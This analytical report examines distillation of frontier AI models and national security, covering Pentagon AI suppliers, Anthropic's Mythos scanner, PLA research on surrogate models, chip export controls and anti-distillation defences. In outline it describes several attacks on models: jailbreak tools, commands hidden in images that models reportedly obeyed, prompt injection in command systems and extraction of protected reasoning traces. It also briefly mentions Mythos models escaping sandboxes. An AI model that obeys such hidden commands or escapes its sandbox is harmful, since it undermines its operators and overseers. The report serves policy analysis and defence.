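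Much of the Pentagon's classified AI work used to run on Claude. When Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon refused them and declared the company a supply-chain risk. By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and Maven had switched months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok.

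Cyber defenders still use Claude heavily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and these organisations had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The programme therefore also protects US allies.

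The US government's own access has been less steady. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, gained access to Mythos Preview in June, according to unnamed sources (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's successor, when the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By the end of November, verified public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic (2026, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*).

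### One deployment, layer by layer

OpenAI has published an unusual amount about how it supplies models to the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) covers classified work, and *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) covers the unclassified portal. The table draws on both to outline what an adversary could learn from a distilled replica of the public ChatGPT.

| Layer | What OpenAI has disclosed | Would the replica reveal it? |
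|---|---|---|
| Base model | A model with its safety training intact, run only in the cloud | Partly |
| Special training | A custom version for GenAI.mil, without details of any retraining | No |
| Instructions | Nothing specific | No |
| Private data | Data on GenAI.mil stays in the government's environment and does not train public models | No |
| Filters | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates itself | No |
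| Monitoring | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances | No |
| Human decision | A person must approve high-stakes decisions wherever law or policy requires it | No |

Six of the seven layers are out of reach, but the system is less safe than that suggests. If a staff officer pastes in a document and asks for a summary, the result depends almost entirely on the base model, including how it weighs uncertain reports and whether it follows an instruction hidden in the document. OpenAI also says it does not give the Pentagon models without safety training, so the military version may behave much like the public one.

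Special training could make the models defenders use behave differently from the public ones. In 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at interpreting defence documents, cybersecurity data and some languages. Even a replica that matched the public Claude's refusals perfectly would give a poor idea of what Claude Gov refuses.

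The Pentagon may struggle to add much training of its own on classified data. Harper quotes an official who said that the department can't use commercial data centres for this and wants Congress to fund secure ones. Until it has them, much of the secret knowledge in these systems probably comes from documents that the model reads when someone asks a question. An adversary's replica wouldn't have those documents, but an adversary who had stolen some, or could guess roughly what they contained, could give that material to the replica and see what it recommended.

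Human review is a harder safeguard to judge. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days means an average of about 342 a day. Many people could have shared the reviewing, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But at that pace, a reviewer who had found the system reliable all week might not look closely at the one recommendation an adversary had influenced.

### Predicting what a code scanner will miss

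The clearest case for a replica involves software flaws. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of 100 flaws in software that its opponents use, and keeps them secret for future operations. Each becomes useless once a defender finds and fixes it, so the agency would like to know which flaws Mythos can't find.

If the agency collected answers about software flaws from Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, it would mostly be copying a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it launched together in June, are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to selected defenders with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while anyone could buy Fable 5. But when Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. The same happens with requests that look like distillation.

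Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions of Firefox may not have had the same number of flaws, and Opus 4.8 is newer than the model Mozilla used. Even so, a replica of an Opus model would probably miss many flaws that Mythos finds.

A weak replica limits what the agency can learn. Suppose the agency's replica finds 32 of 100 flaws and the defenders' scanner finds 71, the same gap as between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 on CAISI's hacking challenges. The agency wants to pick one of the 29 flaws that the scanner misses.

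| How the agency picks a flaw | Chance that the scanner misses it |
|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 29% |
| From the 68 the replica misses, if the two models' misses are unrelated | 29% |
| From the 68 the replica misses, if these include all 29 the scanner misses | 43% |
| With the scanner's exact weights, used in the same way | Close to 100% |

Even in the best case for a distilled replica, the agency's odds rise only from 29% to 43%, because the replica misses so many flaws that the agency learns little from a miss. It learns more from the 32 flaws the replica does find. In that best case the scanner will find all of them too, so the agency knows which secrets to use soon or give up on.

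What defenders miss depends on their methods as well as their model. Anthropic gives qualifying security teams tools that map a program's code, send several AI agents to search it and sort the results. A team that runs more searches will presumably find more flaws, so two teams with the same model weights could have different blind spots. The size of those blind spots is also unclear. Outside firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software and found that 90.6% were real. This measures only false alarms, and Anthropic's update gives no figure for real flaws that the model missed.

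Human review is little help against flaws that an AI scanner misses. In Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, a person must approve every patch before anyone can apply it. The reviewer may notice a false alarm or a bad repair, but has nothing to review if the scanner doesn't report a flaw.

The agency might do better to use the scanner itself. Since August, business customers on Claude's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive findings and suggested patches but can't question the model directly. Such a report is better evidence of what Mythos 5 detects than a distilled replica's output. But the agency would have to show Anthropic the code, and Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days. If the scanner found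 the flaw, the flaw would no longer be secret. Avoiding that risk may be the main advantage of a private replica.

A model's blind spots also change between versions. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, and that the last is better at finding flaws than its predecessor. It might now catch a flaw that the summer version missed. The filters change too. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new public version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before.

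For now, an adversary may gain more from a replica's skill at finding flaws than from anything it reveals about Mythos. By late May, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. A rival with a good enough model could search the same public code for unpatched flaws, whether or not the model resembled Mythos. It might not even need a replica, since Anthropic says many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws.

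### What Chinese military researchers have published

The Jamestown Foundation's review of Chinese papers from July 2026 offers some evidence that military researchers are interested in using replicas as practice targets. The most relevant study came from Air Force Engineering University, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) Information Engineering University and an undisclosed PLA unit. According to Jamestown, the researchers distilled several teacher models into a surrogate, then built tools to attack it.

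Civilian researchers routinely use the same method. Jamestown doesn't identify the teachers, so the study might not have involved a Western frontier model. It also doesn't report how often the attacks worked on the teachers as well. A project on protecting military data funded the work. Jamestown infers that the PLA wants models good enough to control all its military data. A simpler explanation is that the researchers studied attacks to protect China's own systems, though what they learned could be used for attack or defence.

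Another paper, a survey of jailbreaks from the PLA's Army Engineering University, proposes distilling knowledge of how to break a model's safeguards into small, fast tools that can attack continuously. It says such tools work very well against commercial models with strong safety training. The distilled tool learns how to attack, so it doesn't need to resemble the model it targets.

The experiment closest to a military system didn't need a replica either. Jamestown reports that researchers from Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude allegedly read and followed the commands. The researchers could test the real models because anyone can send them pictures.

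Some of the review's citations are unreliable. For the Nanjing experiment, it cites a paper about attacks on watermarks, the hidden marks that can show where a model or its text came from. A paper on prompt injection in military command systems, cited in another footnote, fits much better. Its title mentions defence as well as attack, so its authors may have been worried about Chinese command systems. Two other footnotes also seem misplaced. One should support a claim about PLA-linked researchers removing watermarks, and the other a claim that researchers distilled Claude into a tool for monitoring social media.

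At least one of Jamestown's descriptions looks wrong. It says researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China tried to help distillation attacks avoid detection, but their paper's title is about planting a hidden backdoor in a model that several parties train together. The researchers appear to use distillation to disguise the backdoor, which has little to do with copying an American model.

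Not all of the military papers concern attacks. A PLA unit that may belong to the Rocket Force distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models for summarising computer code. Its researchers wanted the smaller models to gain that skill, and judged them by the quality of their summaries.

Jamestown cautions that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so these papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 and show the minimum that Chinese researchers can do now. The most sensitive work would also presumably never appear in a journal. But published experiments don't always lead to practical use, and nothing in the review shows that the PLA turned any of these into a working operation.

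### How long a replica stays useful

Slow military updates would help an adversary. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT began in February 2026, and that an OpenAI official in June expected it in early July, but it arrived on 31 August. This was a first launch, so later updates may be quicker. The Pentagon's AI strategy calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy memo as making this "a primary procurement criterion".

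Suppose an adversary needs 90 days from a model's public release to build and study a replica, and the military keeps each model for 150 days. If the military adopts the model 30 days after release, it will retire the model on day 180, and the adversary will have 90 days to use what it has learned. If adoption takes 180 days, the adversary will be ready before the model enters service and can exploit its weaknesses for the full 150 days.

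An abrupt change of supplier can make a rival's study of a model useless. A rival that had spent the winter studying Claude to understand Maven would have found by summer that Maven no longer used it. The Pentagon switched because of a contract dispute, but the effect on a spy would be the same whatever the reason. However, the rival could easily have learned which models replaced Claude, because a senior official told reporters.

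The Pentagon now deliberately uses several companies' models. The Air Force's Personnel Center page *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that staff can get "a first, second and third opinion". If a misleading document fooled each of three models 20% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, it would fool all three only 0.8% of the time. Real models share weaknesses, so the true figure would be higher. Staff who ask only one model also lose this protection.

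The military is moving more of its work into one system, Maven. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the military's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A weakness in a model that Maven relies on could therefore affect work that used to be spread across several unrelated programs.

An adversary can learn a lot about a planning aid without building a replica. It could describe an imaginary border crisis to the public ChatGPT 1,000 times, changing one detail at a time, and record when the advice changed from waiting to escalating. The answers would come from a model closely related to the military's, while a distilled replica would add its own errors. OpenAI might notice the questions, but they would look much like those of a student or a war-gamer. A replica makes more sense when the questions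 themselves would reveal something, as with the secret software flaws, or when the provider's filters block them.

There appears to be no publicly known case of a state using a replica against a Western defensive system in service, and Jamestown's review describes none. The nearest example is the researchers' 2019 test against Proofpoint's email filter. But a successful operation could easily stay hidden, because the defender would see only the final attempt.

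## What limits replication even when nobody intervenes?

Even if no provider blocked accounts and no government threatened penalties, a rival that could collect as many of Claude's answers as it liked would still need time, skilled engineers, and chips to train and run a model. US export controls cause much of China's chip shortage, but they hold back all Chinese AI development, including work that doesn't copy other models.

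### A tenfold gap in compute

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Distillation may cut costs several-fold, but that alone would not close the gap.

Copied data replaces only part of the work that uses chips. Most of a developer's compute goes into experiments. For example, a developer can't learn from Claude's answers how much of Claude's text to mix with its own data. To find out, it might train 20 small models on different mixtures and compare them. It would then have to test the best mixtures again at a larger scale, because a mixture that suits a small model may not suit a big one.

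Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 100 billion tokens of copied answers, then has it attempt 100,000 problems 64 times each, using 50,000 tokens per attempt. The attempts total 320 billion tokens. Each of these takes about eight arithmetic operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to learn from it, while a fine-tuning token takes only the six. The reinforcement learning therefore takes over four times as much arithmetic as the fine-tuning. The difference in computing time would be larger, because chips work less efficiently when a model writes text one token at a time than when it reads finished text.

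Serving customers takes chips that could be used for research. If a company with 20,000 chips uses 8,000 to serve its users and demand doubles, it has only 4,000 left for research instead of 12,000. A popular replica can therefore delay the next one. Publishing the weights can free some of those chips, since other companies can then run the model on their own.

An intelligence agency that only wants a surrogate for private tests has no customers to serve, so it could run a single copy on a handful of servers. A shortage of chips therefore probably limits the economic gain from copying more than it limits what an adversary can learn about Western defences.

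Good engineering can make up for much of a shortage of compute, though. Yu (2026) notes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot's K3 approached the performance of leading American systems even though the company had comparatively limited computing resources.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Confidence in the estimate | Score on Epoch AI's index |
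|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of GPT-5 with about a sixteenth of the training compute. OpenAI's scores rose about 0.8 points a month from GPT-4, in March 2023, to GPT-5, so five points represent roughly six months of progress. Grok 4 used over 100 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only about two points higher, although Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. These compute figures cover only training and leave out experiments and any help from the answers of other companies' models.

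Epoch AI doubts that such efficiency can make up for a tenfold gap. A company short of chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, and DeepSeek has found several good ones. But its bigger rivals can read its papers and use the same ideas. Some innovations, including the transformer, also save more compute for developers who train larger models.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much over the years, which would explain why the gap in ability hasn't either. It doesn't expect Chinese developers to catch up much in the next two or three years. Z.AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

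### Getting hold of the chips

The US government bars exports to China of Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell and Rubin lines. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Chinese developers can instead buy the less powerful H200, use smuggled chips, or rent computing time in a third country, often in Southeast Asia. Washington began allowing H200 sales in 2026 in return for 25% of the proceeds, but its conditions have complicated shipments, and Beijing is reportedly hesitant to buy. Renting became popular because the controls restricted where a chip could be shipped, not who could use it.

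When Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation in July, he also alleged that it had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he published no evidence and that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

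More detailed evidence appeared in November in financing documents seen by Bloomberg, which Stan (2026) summarises in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. The documents describe an August deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, also Blackwells, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, whose website calls it a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner.

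Servers of this kind normally hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover only 256 chips, while a frontier training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands. The price, about $2 million per server, is roughly 4.5 times the American rate by Bloomberg's estimate. Even if these documents are wrong, B300 servers sell at a premium in China, which suggests they are very scarce there. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of restricted chips, so the shortage would presumably be worse if the controls worked perfectly.

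A US government rule that took effect on 19 November restricts renting as well. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains how it works.

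A supplier of advanced chips now needs a US licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips between linked sites.

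Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally removed a 2025 export control on model weights that the government had decided not to enforce.

A developer could still train a modest model below the threshold. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as the H100, so 760 H100s could repeat it in five months. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, compared with V3's 37 billion, so training a model like K3 on the same amount of text would take about 14 months. Newer chips wouldn't help, because the threshold is based on total performance, not the number of chips.

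This makes the reported effect on Moonshot plausible. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas compute. Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early next year, so it has little reason to exaggerate its difficulties in public. But the forecast depends on a complete loss of access, and the rule requires a licence for such access rather than banning it.

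Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, matches models three or four times as large. If that is true, better design has made up for some of the missing compute.

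Companies anticipated the restrictions. A week before the rule took effect, Chinese developers were hurrying to rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Nvidia had reportedly told data-centre customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). The restrictions may hit Moonshot particularly hard, because its next model, K4, will reportedly be significantly larger than K3. Moonshot was already looking for more Blackwell chips in July, according to Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026).

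The effects have since spread to China's largest technology companies. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported on 2 December that all three were moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and might move up to half of its budget for those chips and related hardware. But Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. The three companies were still waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

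The shortage could ease over time. Z.AI already has a data centre that uses only Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls encourage China to develop rivals to Nvidia. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the change in Tencent's budget is an example of what he describes.

### Five months behind

Copying a model takes time, even with enough chips. For Claude Fable 5, the table assumes two months to collect the model's answers and three months to train on them. It ignores the weeks in June when Anthropic suspended the model.

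| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Releases Fable 5 | Starts collecting answers |
| Early August | | Starts training |
| Early November | Releases Fable 5.2 | Releases a replica of Fable 5 |

In this example, the replica arrives at about the same time as Fable 5's successor, so it never competes with Fable 5 while Fable 5 is Anthropic's best public model. Customers who are satisfied with the abilities available in June may not mind the delay if the replica has a lower price.

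The delay also keeps growing until the copier releases another model. If it releases one every six months, the newest model it has copied is five months old when a replica appears and 11 months old just before the next one appears, which averages eight months. If the interval doubles to 12 months, as Moonshot reportedly fears, the average rises to 11 months. Each replica would take no longer to make, but customers would use it for longer before a better one replaced it.

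With good preparation, it seems possible to cut the total from five months to two. The three months for training is Epoch AI's rough figure for a completely new run, but a developer can pre-train its own model in advance and use the copied answers only for fine-tuning. At 43,000 chip-hours for 100 billion tokens, 1,000 chips could finish the fine-tuning in under two days. Most of the remaining time would go into cleaning the data, reinforcement learning and testing. A developer could also begin training on the first answers while still collecting the rest.

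A shortage of chips would lengthen the delay. With half as many chips, a three-month training run would take six months, and the replica would arrive eight months behind the original. A failed run could add weeks. If the original's owner used the model internally for three months before releasing it, a replica finished five months after the release would arrive eight months after the owner began using the model.

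AI that speeds up AI research would probably help the leaders more than the copier, because they have the best models and the chips to run many copies of them. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If the leaders began to progress twice as fast, a five-month delay would leave the copier as far behind as a ten-month delay does now. AI could also help the copier clean data and run experiments faster, but the copier has fewer chips and so could run fewer AI researchers.

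### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Some of the knowledge needed to build a complex product exists only in the habits and judgement of the people who build it. For AI, this might include recognising early that a training run is going wrong, or knowing which promising ideas will still work at a larger scale. An adversary can't get this tacit knowledge from a model's answers, and may not find it in stolen documents.

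Political scientists have argued about how much tacit knowledge slows down the copying of weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons technology has become so complex, and the barriers to entry so high, that imitation no longer saves time or money. According to the article's abstract, scholars in their field generally assume that rising states have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use more advanced countries' research for free.

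The Gillis compare two attempts at imitation. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906. The first German equivalent followed in 1909. China has had much more trouble matching American fighter aircraft. The F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 about 12 years later. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they argued that China still lagged in stealth, engines and aerospace software.

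Reliability is a large part of the explanation. The Gillis point out that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in an aircraft with a single engine. At that rate per flight, an air force with 100 such aircraft would have about ten engine failures by the time each had flown 100 times. A thief with complete drawings of the engine might still take years to learn to make it reliably enough.

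In an essay for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Gilli and Gilli (2019) conclude in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* that China must go through long and expensive trial and error, which espionage can shorten only to a limited extent.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that laws also slow imitation. If advanced weapons were so hard to copy, governments would have less need for export controls and intellectual property law. China's difficulties with fighters might therefore be partly a result of those restrictions. The article adds that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, which lets countries acquire advanced weapons legitimately.

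*Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, credits improvements in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing and to foreign components and technology, some of it obtained by spying. This is compatible with the Gillis' claim that the most advanced weapons remain out of reach, but it suggests that stolen technology can be valuable to a country that already has capable factories, even if that country doesn't catch up completely.

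### How rivals rebuilt o1

OpenAI's o1 provided a good test of how far unwritten know-how protects a leader in AI. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and hid the model's reasoning traces. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. According to Epoch AI, several other developers also followed within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

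R1 may have benefited from other OpenAI models' answers, but copied answers alone can't explain how so many developers learned to train reasoning models. Seeing that o1 worked probably encouraged them to make a serious effort, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

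These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the Gillis' argument applied to AI models. A model is much easier to imitate than a fighter jet for at least two reasons. Developers can test a new version thousands of times a day without endangering a pilot, and customers tolerate mistakes that would ground an aircraft. R1 alarmed American investors even though it failed about one in five problems on the AIME mathematics competition.

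The test has a weakness, because outsiders don't hear about the methods that rivals fail to rebuild. OpenAI or Anthropic could have training methods that nobody else has worked out in two years, with little public sign of it. MiniMax's and Z.AI's heavy spending on experiments also suggests that borrowing ideas from others hasn't spared them much trial and error.

People carry tacit knowledge when they change jobs, but relatively few carry it from the United States to China. Epoch AI reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. American companies can also hire people from smaller rivals, so know-how moves in both directions.

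The Gillis' argument applies much better to chips than to models. Like a jet engine, an advanced chip depends on specialised factories, extreme precision and years of practice. Interconnected cites building its own EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, as an example of a really hard problem for China. Unwritten know-how may therefore limit copying mainly by keeping Chinese developers short of compute.

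### Ranking the limits

The table lists the limits in order of how firmly the evidence supports them, with the best-supported first.

| Limit | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Some delay | A copier can't query a model before it has access; Chinese models trailed by at least four months from 2023 to 2025 | Good preparation might cut the delay from copying to about two months |
| Shortage of compute | A tenfold difference in spending; high prices for restricted chips | Kimi K2 Thinking came close to GPT-5 with far less training compute |
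| Slower releases because of the November rule | Moonshot's reported forecast; Tencent's revised budget | Unnamed sources; nobody knows how strictly Washington will enforce it |
| Unwritten know-how about training models | Continued heavy spending on experiments | Rivals rebuilt reasoning models within months |

Copying a model inherently involves delay, but a lack of compute is probably a bigger limit for a rival that wants to make money. Many customers will buy a model that is a few months behind if the price is right. Without enough chips, though, the rival can't serve those customers or train its next model on time.

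## Can companies and governments make copying harder?

American AI companies spent much of 2026 building defences against distillation, while the US government mostly issued warnings and drafted penalties. The Business Times reported in late November that the companies' efforts had slowed Chinese AI development. But nine days earlier, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) had reported that distillation was spreading in China. Both could be true if more companies are copying but each gains less from it.

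### Spotting the copiers

According to CNAS, providers can find clues to copying in what customers ask, who they claim to be, where their traffic comes from and how they behave over time. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business.

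All of these clues can have innocent explanations. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every common method of adversarial distillation also has benign uses. For example, a bank that has Claude grade its customer-service chatbot's answers sends much the same requests as a developer that uses Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning.

Even an accurate filter blocks many honest customers. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a copier, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 from copiers and 999 from everyone else. Anthropic's filter for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许超.

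Judging accounts by their whole record is fairer than judging them by a single alarm. If false alarms were random, an honest account that sent 100 requests would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a one in 6,600 chance of three or more. Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. This approach works less well for honest customers whose ordinary work resembles distillation, because the filter will stop them repeatedly.

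Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands a week, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a short Chinese news item. Copiers can replace banned accounts, though, and the reseller CloseAI lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

Companies can hinder copying more by banning accounts sooner. At the average pace of the alleged Alibaba campaign, an account banned after two hours would have sent about two requests. To send as many requests overall, the copier would have to buy far more accounts or use each one much faster, which would make it easier to spot.

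Identity checks make false accounts more expensive. Just Security reports that Anthropic has strengthened them for the types of access that copiers abused most. Honest customers face more paperwork and delay, and some may not want to hand over identity documents. The checks don't help much when a real person passes them and then sells the account.

### A campaign in fragments

Anthropic said in February that resellers spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. When somebody uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their questions or the answers with the companies that make the models. Many customers have good reasons to want that promise, such as handling medical records, but it also hides part of a distillation campaign from the company best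 placed to recognise it.

Routing services such as OpenRouter further fragment each provider's view of customer activity, because they can send requests under their own credentials and divide them among several providers. The service may know who the customer is but, according to CNAS, has no obligation to tell the provider. An adversary can also run free routing software on its own machines, leaving no intermediary to ask who the customer is.

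American companies could piece together evidence of a copying campaign by comparing records, but they worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share technical warning signs, as the two agencies did for cyber threats in 2014.

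CNAS also proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes that are computed from suspicious prompts but do not reveal their text. Technology companies already use a similar system to remove terrorist material. But an ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, and Anthropic has described accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on a prompt. The database would therefore need codes that stay similar when the prompts are similar.

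Companies have different reasons to cooperate. A frontier developer wants to protect its lead, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn money by hosting many developers' models, including those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Even Anthropic admits that doing nothing would have been easier, because illicit distillers are paying customers. It says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. One trillion output tokens would cost $40 million at Fable 5.2's list price, or $10 million at Sonnet 5's.

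That total also suggests that the campaigns disclosed in February were a small part of the problem, since the highest estimate for those was 400 billion tokens. The new total may include customers' questions as well as Claude's answers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Hiding the reasoning

The best measurements companies have published are of defences that protect reasoning traces. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports a similar finding from OpenAI for coding and defensive security work.

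Hiding the traces therefore leaves a copier with a weaker student, but a student that scores 71.8% after training on summaries is still very useful. We can't tell from those two scores alone how much of the gain from distillation remains, because that also depends on how good the student was beforehand.

Encrypting the traces isn't enough to protect them. A customer's program sends the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that the model can read it and continue its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated exchanges with the model until it reproduced the protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or entering its databases. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, and the company disclosed the campaign on 30 September.

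Anthropic's main answer is a feature called preserved thinking. When a developer sends encrypted reasoning back to Claude's API, the API now checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are exactly those that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, continues without the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August on four slightly older models. On several of the newest models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again, so a banned copier can't simply move a collection of encrypted traces to a new account.

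OpenAI has introduced a similar check, along with filters that scan for reasoning in places where a model might leak it. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes these as part of a layered approach that also includes training the model and investigating coordinated campaigns.

| What the company measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attempts that recovered reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
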